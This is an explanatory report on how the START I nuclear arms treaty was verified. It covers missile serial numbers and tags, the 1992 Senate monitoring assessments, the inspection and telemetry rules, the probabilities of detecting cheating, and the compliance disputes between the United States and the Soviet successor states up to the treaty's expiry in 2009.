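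If nobody can copy the tags, inspectors who check 40 randomly chosen tanks at one site have about a 98 per cent chance of catching the violation on their first visit. About one tank in eleven is illegal, so the chance that all 40 are legal is (10/11)⁴⁰, or about 2 per cent.

Serial numbers on START I's mobile missiles worked better than the painted numbers in this example, because the Americans also knew where each missile should be. Suppose the owner builds a second missile numbered K-4417 and keeps it at base B. If the records put K-4417 at base A, inspectors at B can expose the duplicate by reading that one canister. To avoid this, the owner has to keep the duplicate at A and hide the original from inspectors, which is possible but has to be done for every inspection.

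Swapping missiles inside a canister was easier to hide. The owner could take out the original, put in an undeclared missile and leave K-4417 on the outside. Inspectors could not notice the swap until the elimination, and even then the owner could have painted S-2093 on the replacement. Comparing the two numbers would reveal a careless swap or a clerical error, but probably not a careful forgery. Missiles built before the treaty had no declared first-stage number to check.

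| False statement by the owner | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| An extra missile with an invented number is one of the declared ones | One reading |
| An accident destroyed K-4417, which is in fact still in service | One reading at any later inspection |
| K-4417 is at base A, when it is at base B | One reading at B |
| There is only one K-4417 | A reading where the records do not place it, or a sight of both twins |
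| K-4417 still contains its original missile | The first-stage number, if inspectors can see it and the owner has not copied it |
| There are no other missiles | Nothing, as long as the hidden missiles stay away from inspected sites |

The tamper-resistant tags that the treaty gave up would have dealt with the twins, and a tag on the first stage might have dealt with the swaps. Tags would not have addressed the danger in the last row of the table, which had worried American officials in 1989. A state willing to run a secret missile factory had little reason to bring its missiles to a declared base and forge numbers for them.

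Fetter and Garwin had suggested a middle course, in which each weapon would have both a plain number and a pattern that nobody could copy. Inspectors would read all the numbers but check only a few patterns, perhaps by comparing a close-up photograph of a hand-painted number with an earlier photograph. START I adopted only the plain number.

### Tags that stay beside the weapon

In the early 1990s, Sandia engineers proposed the "buddy tag," a sealed box that the owner keeps near each weapon without attaching it. A tag need not belong to any particular weapon. In *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) revived the idea for a possible future limit on warheads, because a state might refuse to let anyone attach a device to a warhead.

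Each state receives one tag for every weapon it has declared. When the other side calls an inspection, nothing may enter or leave the chosen site. The inspectors arrive a day or two later and count the weapons and the tags. If there are 11 weapons and 10 tags, the state has one weapon too many.

The obvious way to cheat would be to rush in an extra tag from another site, so each box contains a motion sensor that must show whether anyone has moved the box more than a metre since the inspection began. The sensor must also ignore vibration and movements of less than 75 centimetres, or passing lorries would set it off.

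Suppose a state is allowed 100 warheads but has 110, spread evenly over ten sites. It has only 100 tags, so each site has 11 warheads and ten tags, and an inspection of any site exposes the violation. If the state puts all ten extra warheads at one site, the chance that a single inspection exposes the violation falls to one in ten. As with the 100 missiles in the deployment area, the state is less likely to be caught if it keeps its illegal weapons together.

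The team built a working prototype with a small commercial computer and a precise motion sensor. Its batteries lasted a little over a day, far too little for a tag that had to run for years. One reviewer, Sabina Jordan, who had led the engineering of the original buddy tag, suggested that the owner switch the tags on only when the other side called an inspection. The owner would have to do this within a strict time limit, so that nobody could bring in a tag from elsewhere before turning it on. The team planned to use Sandia's reflective particle tag to prove that each box was genuine.

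Critics asked what buddy tags would add to a declaration of how many warheads were at each site. DeLand and colleagues replied that inspectors can check a declaration against what they find at one site, but this does not tell them whether the national total is right. Because the other side issues a fixed number of tags, finding fewer tags than warheads at any site means that the national total is too high. The tags might let a state keep its warheads' locations secret, though the other side would probably want wide access to sites in return.

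Mock-ups are a harder problem because the owner could put a dummy beside a tag and hide the real warhead elsewhere. An inspector who only looked at the container would not know. Inspectors could seal the containers, or measure a random sample of them to confirm that they held warheads, but either measure would bring back some of the intrusion that the buddy tag was supposed to avoid.

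## What declarations and national monitoring could confirm: the 1992 assessments

A state could hide missiles before the treaty and keep them away from its declared bases without having to forge any serial numbers. In 1992 the US Senate had to decide how much the risk of this mattered. START I provided no neutral body to check the Soviet declarations, so senators needed to know how well American intelligence agencies and inspectors could check them.

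The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (1992) came out on 29 September, two days before the Senate approved the treaty. It summarised a secret report of more than 160 pages. Committee staff read the intelligence agencies' joint estimate and several hundred other documents. The committee heard from the chief American negotiator, intelligence officials and a general from the Joint Staff in two closed hearings.

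### What the Americans could count

The director of central intelligence told the committee he was "confident that we can monitor most aspects of the Treaty well". The committee agreed, with exceptions. The table lists the committee's findings and the main means of checking each item.

| Declared item | Main means of checking | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of deployed silo ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers | Satellites, inspections | "Virtual certainty" |
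| Number of deployed mobile ICBMs | Satellites, open displays, notifications, serial numbers, inspections | Adequate |
| Warheads attributed to each missile type | Telemetry, the agreed figures in the MOU | High |
| Technical characteristics of missiles | Exhibitions, telemetry | High for many, but not all |
| Conversion and elimination of weapons | Notifications, satellites, inspections | High |
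| Re-entry vehicles actually on a deployed missile | Ten inspections a year | Not reliable from intelligence alone |
| Three re-entry vehicles on every deployed SS-N-18 | None when the Soviet Union declared it in 1990 | Could not tell |
| Non-deployed mobile ICBMs | Factory-gate monitoring, serial numbers, inspections of declared stores | "Questionable" |
| Total stock of non-deployed missiles | The same, for mobile types | Could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures |
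| Range and arming of air-launched cruise missiles, and the number on each bomber | Exhibitions, inspections of some air bases | Relatively low |

The "virtual certainty" in the first row applied only "under current practices", that is, if the other side kept building and basing its weapons as before.

Confidence was lowest for things that a roof or a nose cone could hide. Satellites could count the submarines that carried SS-N-18s and the launch tubes on each one, but they could not see how many re-entry vehicles were on a missile. Because the treaty counted each SS-N-18 as three warheads whatever it carried, the Americans could be sure of the official total but not of the number of warheads actually on the missiles.

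American choices caused some of the low confidence. The telemetry rules did not cover cruise missiles or bombers, and officials told the committee that they had put the flexibility of American bombers ahead of better verification. Bombers mattered more to the American force than to the Russian one. The Joint Staff also considered them poor weapons for a surprise attack because they fly slowly.

### Why a false entry was hard to maintain

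The Office of Technology Assessment compared monitoring to assembling a puzzle. A cheating state must hide some pieces and fake others so that the false picture holds together for years. It does not know which pieces its opponent already has, because many of the opponent's monitoring methods are secret.

Suppose a state declares nine mobile missiles at a base but keeps ten there. To avoid detection, it must ensure that satellite photographs never show ten launchers, even when the other side asks for a display in the open. Radio signals from the base must be consistent with nine missiles, and the tenth must travel unannounced and unseen. If that missile came through a monitored factory gate, the other side has its serial number and expects to find it somewhere. Once inspectors name the base, the state has about an hour to move the missile out before restrictions on leaving the site take effect.

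Each check can be fairly weak. If five independent checks each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing the tenth missile in a given year:

chance that all five miss it in one year = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

chance that all five miss it for two years = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

The state would have about a 67 per cent chance of exposure in the first year and 89 per cent within two. These figures are too high for real checks of the same strength, which are not fully independent. A shed that hides a missile from a satellite may also hide it from an aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment thought nobody could calculate such a probability for the whole system, and that confidence in it would remain a matter of judgement. It also pointed out that deterrence does not require certainty. A government that fears exposure may decide not to cheat even if it would probably succeed.

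The office therefore wanted to observe weapons at several stages, including production, testing, storage, repair and elimination. Like tags, inspections of declared sites would push illegal missiles into a separate hidden system, which satellites might find.

### What inspectors added

START I's inspections checked information that the Americans already had from declarations and satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which reproduces the US government's commentary, lists twelve types of inspection, three of them at exhibitions of weapons.

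| Inspection | What it checked | Timing or quota |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | The first full declaration | 45 to 165 days after entry into force |
| Data update | Later declarations | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site visits; at most two at any one site |
| Suspect site | That listed plants were not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages | Within the same 15 |
| New facility | The first declaration for a new site | Within 60 days of notification |
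| Re-entry vehicle | That a missile did not exceed its attributed number | 10 a year; at most two at any one base |
| Post-dispersal | That mobile launchers had returned from an exercise or were otherwise accounted for | Up to 40 per cent of the bases involved |
| Conversion or elimination | That the owner had followed the agreed procedure | As needed |
| Close-out | That a site had shut down | Within 60 days of notification |
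| Formerly declared facility | That a closed site had stayed closed | 3 a year |
| Technical exhibition | The dimensions of each type of missile and mobile launcher | Existing types by 45 days after entry into force |
| Distinguishability exhibition | The differences between kinds of bomber and cruise missile | Existing types by 45 days after entry into force |
| Baseline exhibition | That non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers met the standards | During the baseline period |

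The parties later moved the baseline period to between 85 and 205 days after entry into force.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the three yearly quotas add up to 28 inspections for about 70 sites in the four successor states. Fifteen data-update visits could reach at most about a fifth of those sites in a year, so an average site could expect one about every five years, though its commander did not know which year.

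Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after landing at an agreed airport. The treaty text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces allowed a team of up to ten people to spend 24 hours there on a data-update inspection, or 32 if the escort agreed. They could post people at the exits and stop any vehicle from leaving until they had inspected it or waived the right to. A measurement within 3 per cent of the declared figure was acceptable. Only the host could use a camera. If a question remained, the host photographed the object, each side kept a print, and both sides' explanations went into a joint report.

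The host also controlled much of what inspectors saw. The State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles* let the host's escort choose whether inspectors would measure a container, look inside it or see its contents removed, though the result had to satisfy the inspectors. As at the factory gates, a host that declared a canister empty had to prove it. If the host declared the canister full, inspectors could only look at the outside and measure it. This made sense for a treaty that limited numbers, because the main worry was an extra missile in a supposedly empty canister. It did little to catch a host that put a dummy in a declared canister and hid the real missile elsewhere.

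The ten re-entry vehicle inspections checked how many re-entry vehicles a missile carried, which satellites could not detect. If a state put too many on a tenth of its missiles, and each inspection examined one missile at random, the chance of catching at least one overloaded missile in ten inspections would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If the state overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The host could keep the front of the missile covered, provided that inspectors could see it held no more than the permitted number. Inspectors might therefore not learn the true number if it was lower, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

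The Senate Intelligence Committee thought these visits would help show over time whether the other side was overloading "at least" its silo missiles. It was less definite about submarine missiles, presumably because inspectors could look at an SLBM only when its submarine was in port.

More inspections would have meant more foreign officers at American sites. The US military had held more than 60 mock inspections and staff visits to find out what it needed to protect. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that preparing tens of sites might cost a few hundred million dollars, and that preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions. It concluded that a right to inspect anywhere at any time was impractical, though such a right might have helped deter cheating.

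### What no one had recorded

All these checks work by finding a contradiction, and a missile that has never appeared in a declaration, a photograph, a notification or an inspection does not contradict anything. In the calculation above, each of the five checks had a 20 per cent chance of success. For a missile in an unknown store, the chances may all be close to zero, and combining the checks would then not help much.

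For the same reason, the treaty was better for checking changes in a missile stock than for checking its initial size. Suppose a state declares 300 mobile missiles. Over the next few years, monitors count 40 new ones at the factory gate, inspectors confirm 25 eliminations, and radars track five test launches. The state should now have 310 missiles, and the other side has evidence for every change. But if the state began with 350 and hid 50, the count would still come to 310.

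In 1992 the Americans did not know exactly how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built, because they had not been able to watch Soviet factory gates continuously before the late 1980s. The director of central intelligence said the Soviets might have stored some undeclared missiles at unidentified sites, but he judged that they had not kept up a large programme to store "several hundred or more".

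The optimistic case in *Verifying START* was that even a few hundred illegal mobile warheads would need command posts, repair shops and test facilities, which the United States would surely detect. That argument is reasonable for a force ready to fight, but weaker for missiles in storage, which need much less support until someone decides to use them.

A recent case had shown that a whole group of missiles could escape notice. Hafemeister, who worked on START I as a Senate staff member, describes it in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to eliminate its shorter-range SS-23 missiles and provided for both data exchanges and inspections. The Soviet Union declared and eliminated 239. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was getting rid of some SS-23s of its own, and the United States learned for the first time of another 72 in East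 Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, or 23 per cent of the combined total of 311.

The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the INF Treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. American officials concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. But according to Hafemeister, the Americans had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that West Germany owned. The declared data had been consistent with everything inspectors saw, and the Americans learned about the missing missiles from a public announcement.

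### The rocket-motor trade

The United States had wanted to make a secret missile stock harder to enlarge. Factory-gate monitoring covered only the assembly plants at Votkinsk in Russia, Pavlograd in Ukraine and Promontory in Utah, so a state could try to assemble extra missiles elsewhere. It would still need solid-fuel rocket motors, so American negotiators asked to monitor the gates of the motor plants as well and to have every motor accounted for.

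Suppose monitors had counted 50 first-stage motors leaving a motor plant, but only 40 missiles had left the assembly plant. The owner would have had to explain where the other ten motors were. Without a count at the motor plant, nobody outside would have known those ten motors existed.

The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually gave way in return for concessions on the U.S. B-1 and B-2 bombers. The signed rules give some idea of what the Americans wanted to protect. The B-2 was exempt from the distinguishability exhibitions, and at bases that held only bombers of its kind, inspectors could check only the weapons storage areas.

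The Senate Intelligence Committee declined to say whether this was a good bargain, but thought that monitoring the motor plants "might have greatly improved" American confidence about undeclared mobile missiles. The chief negotiator conceded that, compared with the 1990 American proposal, the final treaty gave less assurance that nobody was making, storing or assembling extra missiles or motors at undeclared sites.

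Suspect-site inspections could only partly substitute for a permanent count at the gate, because each visit lasted just a day or so. According to Thomson, they covered three sites on each side. They had the advantage of short notice, but each one used up a data-update inspection.

Monitoring motor plants would not have solved the whole problem either, because monitors could have counted only the motors produced after they arrived, and the stock that worried the Americans most might already have existed. A secret assembly plant also carried a risk for its owner, because no missile from its production line would have been flight-tested. The Office of Technology Assessment asked experts whether the Soviets would deploy such missiles. They disagreed, and each camp described its own view as the consensus.

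### Who decided what the evidence meant

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between analysing the evidence, which is mainly technical, and deciding whether it amounts to a violation, which is political. Under START I, each government decided for itself whether the other had violated the treaty.

American officials used a standard they called "effective verification". Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, had defined it in hearings on the INF Treaty as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State Baker repeated this definition for START I in 1992 and added that the United States should also be able to detect patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

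The standard depended on what counted as militarily significant, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would qualify. They said instead that the other side had "little military incentive" to cheat. The Senate Intelligence Committee would have preferred the Chiefs to name the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before the intelligence agencies described what cheating was feasible. The complaint was fair, because without a threshold set in advance, officials could call almost any gap in monitoring acceptable after finding it.

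A government can also misjudge its rival, as happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground nuclear explosions. The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves. Analysts had to correct for differences in the rock under the Soviet and American test sites before comparing the readings.

In 1987 six American agencies split evenly over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. In 1988 the Americans took measurements at the Soviet test site, and in 1990 President Bush withdrew the charge. According to Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical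 lead on testing in 1987, the government had used a correction that was much too small. He believes politics influenced the decision, because the charge helped Washington resist Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. That is one participant's view of the motive, but the even split and the later reversal support his point that the evidence was too weak to justify the charge.

A government that suspected a violation of START I could take the matter to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC). The US government's commentary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, describes the commission's procedures. If one side asked for a meeting, the other had to reply within 14 days and attend. The delegations took turns presiding, and their discussions were confidential.

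A government could call a special session to raise an urgent concern. The other side had seven days to reply and could delay the start by up to ten days from the proposed date. The session could last no longer than 30 days, so that neither side could avoid an answer by prolonging the talks.

The government that raised the concern could also ask to visit the place, even if it was not on any list. The other government could refuse or offer another way to settle the matter. The United States wanted this freedom as much as the Soviet Union did. American officials told the Senate Intelligence Committee that they would arrange a visit to a private company that did no defence work only if the company agreed, because of its constitutional rights.

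The commission also had to decide some matters that the treaty had left open, such as whether the 40 per cent rule for attributing warheads applied to a new missile with a fundamentally new front section. When the committee reported, it was unclear whether all four Soviet successor states would have to approve every decision. The State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* later allowed any of the four to let another represent it at a session.

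The commission had no judge, so a government still dissatisfied after a special session had to decide for itself whether to accept the risk, change its own forces or, in an extreme case, leave the treaty.

### How much depended on the Soviet collapse

The Senate Intelligence Committee could accept the gaps because the successor states posed a reduced threat, which it called "critical" to its general confidence. It said the same gaps would have caused it "much more concern" if the Soviet Union had still been united, aggressive and militarily effective.

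The Soviet collapse had made cheating harder as well as less attractive. Supply chains for strategic weapons that had run between republics now crossed international borders, so a secret programme might have needed help from people in several countries. Money was short, and the press and parliaments had begun to ask questions. The director of central intelligence strongly doubted that the new states could cheat in sophisticated ways in the near term, and perhaps during the life of the treaty.

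The committee's one large reservation came from the biological weapons programme that Russia had inherited. The committee thought the programme might be continuing, and feared this was a sign that the military could also violate START I, either against the wishes of civilian leaders or with the knowledge or support of some of them. It also warned that states sometimes break treaties for reasons that make little military sense to outsiders.

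The Soviet collapse mattered more to some findings than to others. Silos and submarines were large enough to count easily, whoever governed in Moscow. The Americans' willingness to accept unconfirmed figures for stored missiles depended much more on politics, and on the Joint Staff's view that small violations would change little.

The importance of any hidden missiles would have depended on their type. A hundred hidden SS-25s, with one warhead each, would have added about 2 per cent to the 4,900 ballistic missile warheads that the treaty allowed. A hundred hidden SS-24s, with ten each, would have added about 20 per cent, if the owner also had launchers and crews for them. Either case was within the director's upper limit of "several hundred" missiles.

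### What a neutral inspectorate might have changed

An international inspectorate might have judged the evidence more fairly. Its experts would have had no reason to favour one side's nuclear testing policy, and might have questioned the seismic correction before the United States made its accusation in 1987. Other countries could also have relied on its findings, whereas the commission's confidential discussions gave them little information. The Soviets might have been more willing to admit neutral monitors than American officers to their rocket-motor plants, though they may have objected to any foreign presence.

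A neutral body would have had much less information, however, because most American knowledge of Soviet forces came from satellites and other national technical means that it would not have had. It would have had to ask the two governments for intelligence, and they guarded their methods closely. Even complaints between the two sides, like those over encryption under SALT II, risked revealing how a government collected its intelligence. A neutral body would probably have had to share such evidence more widely to justify a finding. It might also have given officials from other countries access to details of missile design, which neither superpower wanted to spread.

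Each government could also act on a suspicion without having to prove it. If American analysts saw something odd at a Russian base, the United States could send inspectors there on short notice without giving a reason. An international body might have needed its members' approval, or a higher standard of proof, before acting.

Neutral international inspectors would not have helped much with undeclared missiles either. They would have visited the same declared sites and had no better way to learn of the 72 SS-23s unless someone told them. To search elsewhere, they would have needed a right of access that both superpowers had refused to give each other.

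The two-sided system suited the United States and Russia because each had its own satellites, missile experts and trained inspectors. Each could also respond with its own forces if it caught the other cheating. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had the same formal rights under the treaty but much less capacity to check American declarations independently, so a neutral inspectorate would have helped them more.

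## The rules in practice, 1994 to 2009

By October 1998 the four Soviet successor states had 1,577 deployed missiles and bombers between them, 23 below the final limit they had to meet by December 2001. Their 7,540 attributed warheads were still 1,540 over the limit for that date. The Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged* (1998) took these figures from the latest data update. It also quoted Steven Steiner, the chief American delegate to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), as saying that the four states had so far eliminated more than 300 ICBMs, 290 ICBM launchers, 170 SLBMs, 130 SLBM launchers and 47 heavy bombers. In the same weeks, the Russian press reported that Moscow was accusing the United States of violating the treaty.

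### Running the inspections

Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had to share the inspection rights that the Soviet Union had negotiated for itself. They agreed with the United States on how to do this in February 1995, in one of the agreements collected with the U.S. State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*. Each state could list inspectors in proportion to the number of sites it had to open, which gave Russia 299, Ukraine 53, Kazakhstan 27 and Belarus 21. Russia could fill up to 70 per cent of the team for a visit it organised to an American site, while each of the other three could supply the leader and up to half the team for a visit of its own.

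The yearly quotas of 28 inspections added up to 420 for each side over fifteen years. This total excludes inspections tied to particular events, such as eliminations. Each party also had to provide about 30 complete sets of data over the same period. From October 1996, a party could state that its technical annexes had not changed instead of providing them again.

### Exchanging the tapes

American officials demonstrated their machines for playing telemetry tapes in Washington in August 1992, and the Russians demonstrated theirs in Moscow the following January. Under the U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol*, each country could send up to 17 people to install its machines in the other country. They could not leave until they and their hosts had confirmed in writing that everything worked. "As a matter of goodwill", the United States added a receiver, filters and demodulators,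 which turn a recorded radio signal back into data.

The US National Security Agency used the Russian machines to process the tapes that Russia supplied. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*, Russia had built the equipment before START and supplied it with Russian-language documents, many spare parts and training for the American staff. Three of the machines went to the National Cryptologic Museum in 2017.

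The commission changed the telemetry deadlines twice. Agreement 35, of 12 December 1995, gave the testing state 65 days instead of 50 to deliver its tapes and data, and gave the receiving state longer to complain. Agreement 41 later extended the time for a reply.

| Step | Original deadline | Amended deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the tapes and data after a flight | 50 days | 65 days |
| Report that a tape is incomplete or unreadable | 45 days | 60 days |
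| Send new copies or an explanation | 30 days | 45 days |
| Longest total wait | 125 days | 170 days |

Belarus and Ukraine did not sign Agreement 35, but under the commission's procedures a state normally accepted an agreement by not objecting within 30 days of receiving the text. The longer deadline therefore probably took effect early in 1996. The parties gave only the standard reason for the change, that it would improve the protocol's "viability and effectiveness". The real reason may have been workload. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 2 to the Telemetry Protocol* required the tapes, summaries, interpretive data and acceleration profile for a flight to arrive together, so one slow item could delay the rest.

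Some of the material that arrived was incomplete. The parties kept individual complaints confidential, but the commission's published statements show the kinds of problems that arose. The main collection of these statements starts with the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) and continues to 2002. In October 1996 the parties confirmed that complaints about tapes would go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in a fixed format. Questions about interpretive data and acceleration profiles went through diplomatic channels and had no deadline, though the parties said that both questions and answers should come as quickly as possible.

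The profiles had gaps where no instrument, on the missile or outside it, had measured the acceleration. In June 1998 Russia gave the commission examples of how to fill them with engineers' estimates. A month later the parties said they would follow this model and mark every estimated stretch, since an analyst might otherwise have taken the owner's estimate for a measurement.

The parties billed each other for telemetry tapes until 1996, when they agreed that the tapes should be free under the treaty.

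### Old missiles with new jobs

Open telemetry was a burden even for a country with no forbidden missile to hide. As the United States retired missiles, it stored their motors, which the US Army wanted as cheap boosters for satellites and missile-defence test targets. *Historic Background*, an Army information paper written after START I had expired, explains that START counted a missile by its first stage, so a rocket built on one of those stages stayed under the treaty's rules whatever it carried.

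The United States had to notify Russia of each launch at least 24 hours ahead and describe the area where debris might fall. It had to leave the boosters' telemetry unencrypted and give Russia the tapes within 65 days. A missile-defence target never reaches orbit, so the exemption for objects in orbit did not cover it and the ordinary limits on encryption applied.

Those limits made some old motors more useful than others for target flights. If a target flew on a first stage from the retired Minuteman II, the Army could encrypt data from the front section after that section separated. If the stage came from a missile type still in service, an encrypted target test might have used up one of the year's two encrypted flights, which the Navy or Air Force might have wanted for its own missile. Either way, Russia would still have received the booster data, including the acceleration and separation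 times. These data could have helped its analysts work out how the target was delivered, though not necessarily what it was meant to imitate. The rules did not apply to the Army's STARS target programme because the treaty exempted the old Polaris motors it used.

The rules also restricted where such rockets could be launched, allowing each side five space launch facilities. The United States had declared two, Wallops Island and Vandenberg Air Force Base, and had approved three more sites without declaring them.

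Launching from another country was more awkward because the treaty prohibited basing ICBMs abroad, and a space launcher built from an ICBM looks much like one. In March 2000 the parties said they would consult one another at least 120 days before declaring a launch site outside their own territory. The owner would keep control of the rocket and operate it with its own staff. The parties had already promised five days' notice before bringing an unused rocket home.

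The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START* reports that neither side wanted to extend the treaty unchanged, partly because some provisions had begun to interfere with military programmes.

### Under the covers

Some of the longest arguments were about inspections of re-entry vehicles, which American crews hid under soft covers. Russian inspectors objected to how the United States presented the Minuteman III, and the dispute reached the commission.

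By June 1997 the Americans were letting inspectors look through viewing ports and were lifting parts of a safety screen so that the inspectors could see the full length of the front section. At one team's request, the crew loosened the cords so that the covers draped over the re-entry vehicles. This showed the vehicles' approximate size and shape, and that the covers did not hang over empty space. The United States insisted that its original practice had complied with the treaty, but said the extra steps should settle the matter. Russia also complained about an inspection of a Peacekeeper (MX) missile in April 1997. The Americans handed over a photograph of what the inspectors had seen and promised to present the missile in the same way in future.

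The Trident II, an American SLBM, mattered more militarily. It counted as eight warheads but could carry twelve, according to the Congressional Research Service, so returning to the full load would have added four warheads to each missile. In 1998 Russia reportedly complained about the number attributed to the missile and about American refusals to allow a complete inspection. The dispute was still unresolved seven years later, when the U.S. Department of Defense's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2005) reaffirmed that no Trident II carried more than eight re-entry vehicles and that none would while the treaty lasted. This promise repeated the legal limit, so Russia still needed inspections to check it.

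American inspectors had a related problem with objects on the front of a missile that the host said were not re-entry vehicles. Agreement 34, signed in September 1995, set out a test with a neutron detector, since nuclear warheads give off neutrons. That December, Russia confirmed that its escorts had to prove to the inspectors' satisfaction that such objects were not re-entry vehicles.

The escort first took two background readings at least ten metres from the object, then two readings of the object itself. The object passed if its average was no higher than:

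comparison number = *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up

Here *B* is the average background count. If *B* is 100, the limit is 140. Neutron counts vary at random, and when each count is the average of two readings, the difference between the object's count and the background has a standard deviation of about √*B*. A harmless object would therefore fail only about once in 30,000 tests. The escort had to find another place if the background was above 450, because a high background can hide a weak source. An object could add 85 counts and still pass when the background was 450, compared with 40 when it was 100.

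Neither side trusted the other's detectors, so the host could partly dismantle a set before letting the inspecting side use it. The inspecting side then kept the set in tamper-proof containers at the airport.

### Measuring canisters and housing launchers

American inspectors also wanted to measure the canisters of Russian mobile missiles while the canisters were on their launchers. A missile's dimensions helped show whether it was an existing type or a new one, which could have a different warhead number. In March 2002 the two governments reached a compromise that left their legal disagreement unresolved. The Americans could measure one SS-25 canister on a launcher each year, and one for each variant and each new type. Russia would provide photographs of the parts that distinguished each variant's canister and launcher.

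These measurements could confirm what a type looked like, but not that every canister matched it. The Soviet Union had declared 288 deployed SS-25s in 1990, so one measurement a year covered a tiny sample. A mistake about a single canister would have mattered little, but passing off a new missile as an old type could have mattered much more.

Russia also lacked the money to finish shelters for 18 SS-25 launchers at two bases, Drovyanaya and Yoshkar-Ola, so it kept the launchers in maintenance buildings. In August 2000 the United States agreed to tolerate this temporarily. Whenever it requested an inspection or an open display at the maintenance buildings, the same procedure would immediately apply to any shelters in the restricted area, finished or not. Otherwise Russia could have shown nine launchers in one place while keeping nine undeclared ones in the other. The 18 missiles carried one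 warhead each, together less than 2 per cent of the warhead limit for mobile ICBMs, but the United States warned that it would withdraw the arrangement if Russia extended the practice to other launchers.

### Smaller quarrels and Russian complaints

Russia raised most of the disputes below. The later complaints come from a report that its foreign ministry published on 7 August 2010. *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (Collina and Crail, 2010) describes that report.

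| Issue | How it ended | Military importance |
|---|---|---|
| Russian inspectors saw an undeclared Poseidon SLBM at a US Navy museum | The United States said it would add the missile to the database (1995) | None; it was an inert model |
| Russia classed 26 old Minuteman I first stages as Minuteman IIIs | The United States put identifying decals on them but rejected the label (1996) | None; the treaty did not limit spare missiles of either type |
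| The United States worked on B-1B bombers at operational bases instead of the repair site | The Americans cited an urgent safety fault (1996); Russia was still complaining in 1998 | Limited; the work replaced covers on attachment points for weapon pylons |
| Russia wanted access to more buildings at the Silverdale submarine base | Still under discussion in 1998 | Depends on what the buildings could hold |
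| Russia said the United States had to destroy whole Peacekeeper missiles, not just first stages | Both sides restated their positions in 2000 | Small; the upper stages alone are not an ICBM |
| The United States converted five silos at Vandenberg to hold missile-defence interceptors | Unresolved when the treaty expired | Small in number, though Russia saw a breach |
| Russia doubted that B-1 bombers converted to conventional weapons would stay that way | Unresolved when the treaty expired | Little under START, which still counted them |

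The Minuteman decals were a simpler version of the tags American laboratories had developed. The first stages of the Minuteman II and III looked identical from the outside, so the United States marked each with a Roman numeral. Inspectors could then count the two types separately, but they had to trust that the United States had labeled the stages correctly.

### The official verdicts

US law requires a compliance report every year, but the State Department published none between 2005 and 2010. The July 2010 report found that Russia had kept within the treaty's central limits for all fifteen years, but that several long-standing issues were unresolved when the treaty expired. According to Collina and Crail, the State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) had reached the same conclusion about the central limits.

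Politicians and journalists read these findings differently because the Senate was about to vote on New START. Republican senators said the 2005 report had highlighted "direct violations of START I" (Pincus and Sheridan, *Report finds Russians may not be in compliance, could sink new START*). The Washington Times (2010) wrote that Russia had continued to violate provisions of the treaty until it expired. The Arms Control Association (2010) replied that the new report contained no such finding.

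Rose Gottemoeller, the assistant secretary of state responsible for verification, told senators that the two sides had settled most disputes, including the most serious ones, over the movement of SS-27 mobile launchers and American inspections of re-entry vehicles on certain Russian missiles. She said the disputes usually came from different readings of complicated inspection rules, and that the unresolved ones were minor technical matters that "went away when START went out of force".

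Her account fits the published disputes fairly well, but she went too far in saying that neither side had ever accused the other of a violation. The Russian press had reported such accusations in 1998, and the Russian report of August 2010 called the Vandenberg silo conversions "contrary to the provisions of the treaty". Some disputes ended only because the treaty expired, including the one over those silos, which was never resolved to Russia's satisfaction.

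Official compliance reports can also make a treaty look worse than it was. When the Senate approved START I, it asked the president to compare the military importance of past Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister found that the resulting report of March 1993 gave 11 pages to violations and 2.3 to compliance. It listed six INF Treaty violations, which he attributed mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, but left out the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed.

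### Errors found and stores not found

The disputes are good evidence that inspectors noticed even small discrepancies, such as a model missile in a museum and a few railway spurs left off diagrams. Governments had to explain the discrepancies, and often changed a diagram, a label or a procedure. But the published cases all concerned declared weapons, known sites or objects in plain view, and none began with the discovery of a secret missile store.

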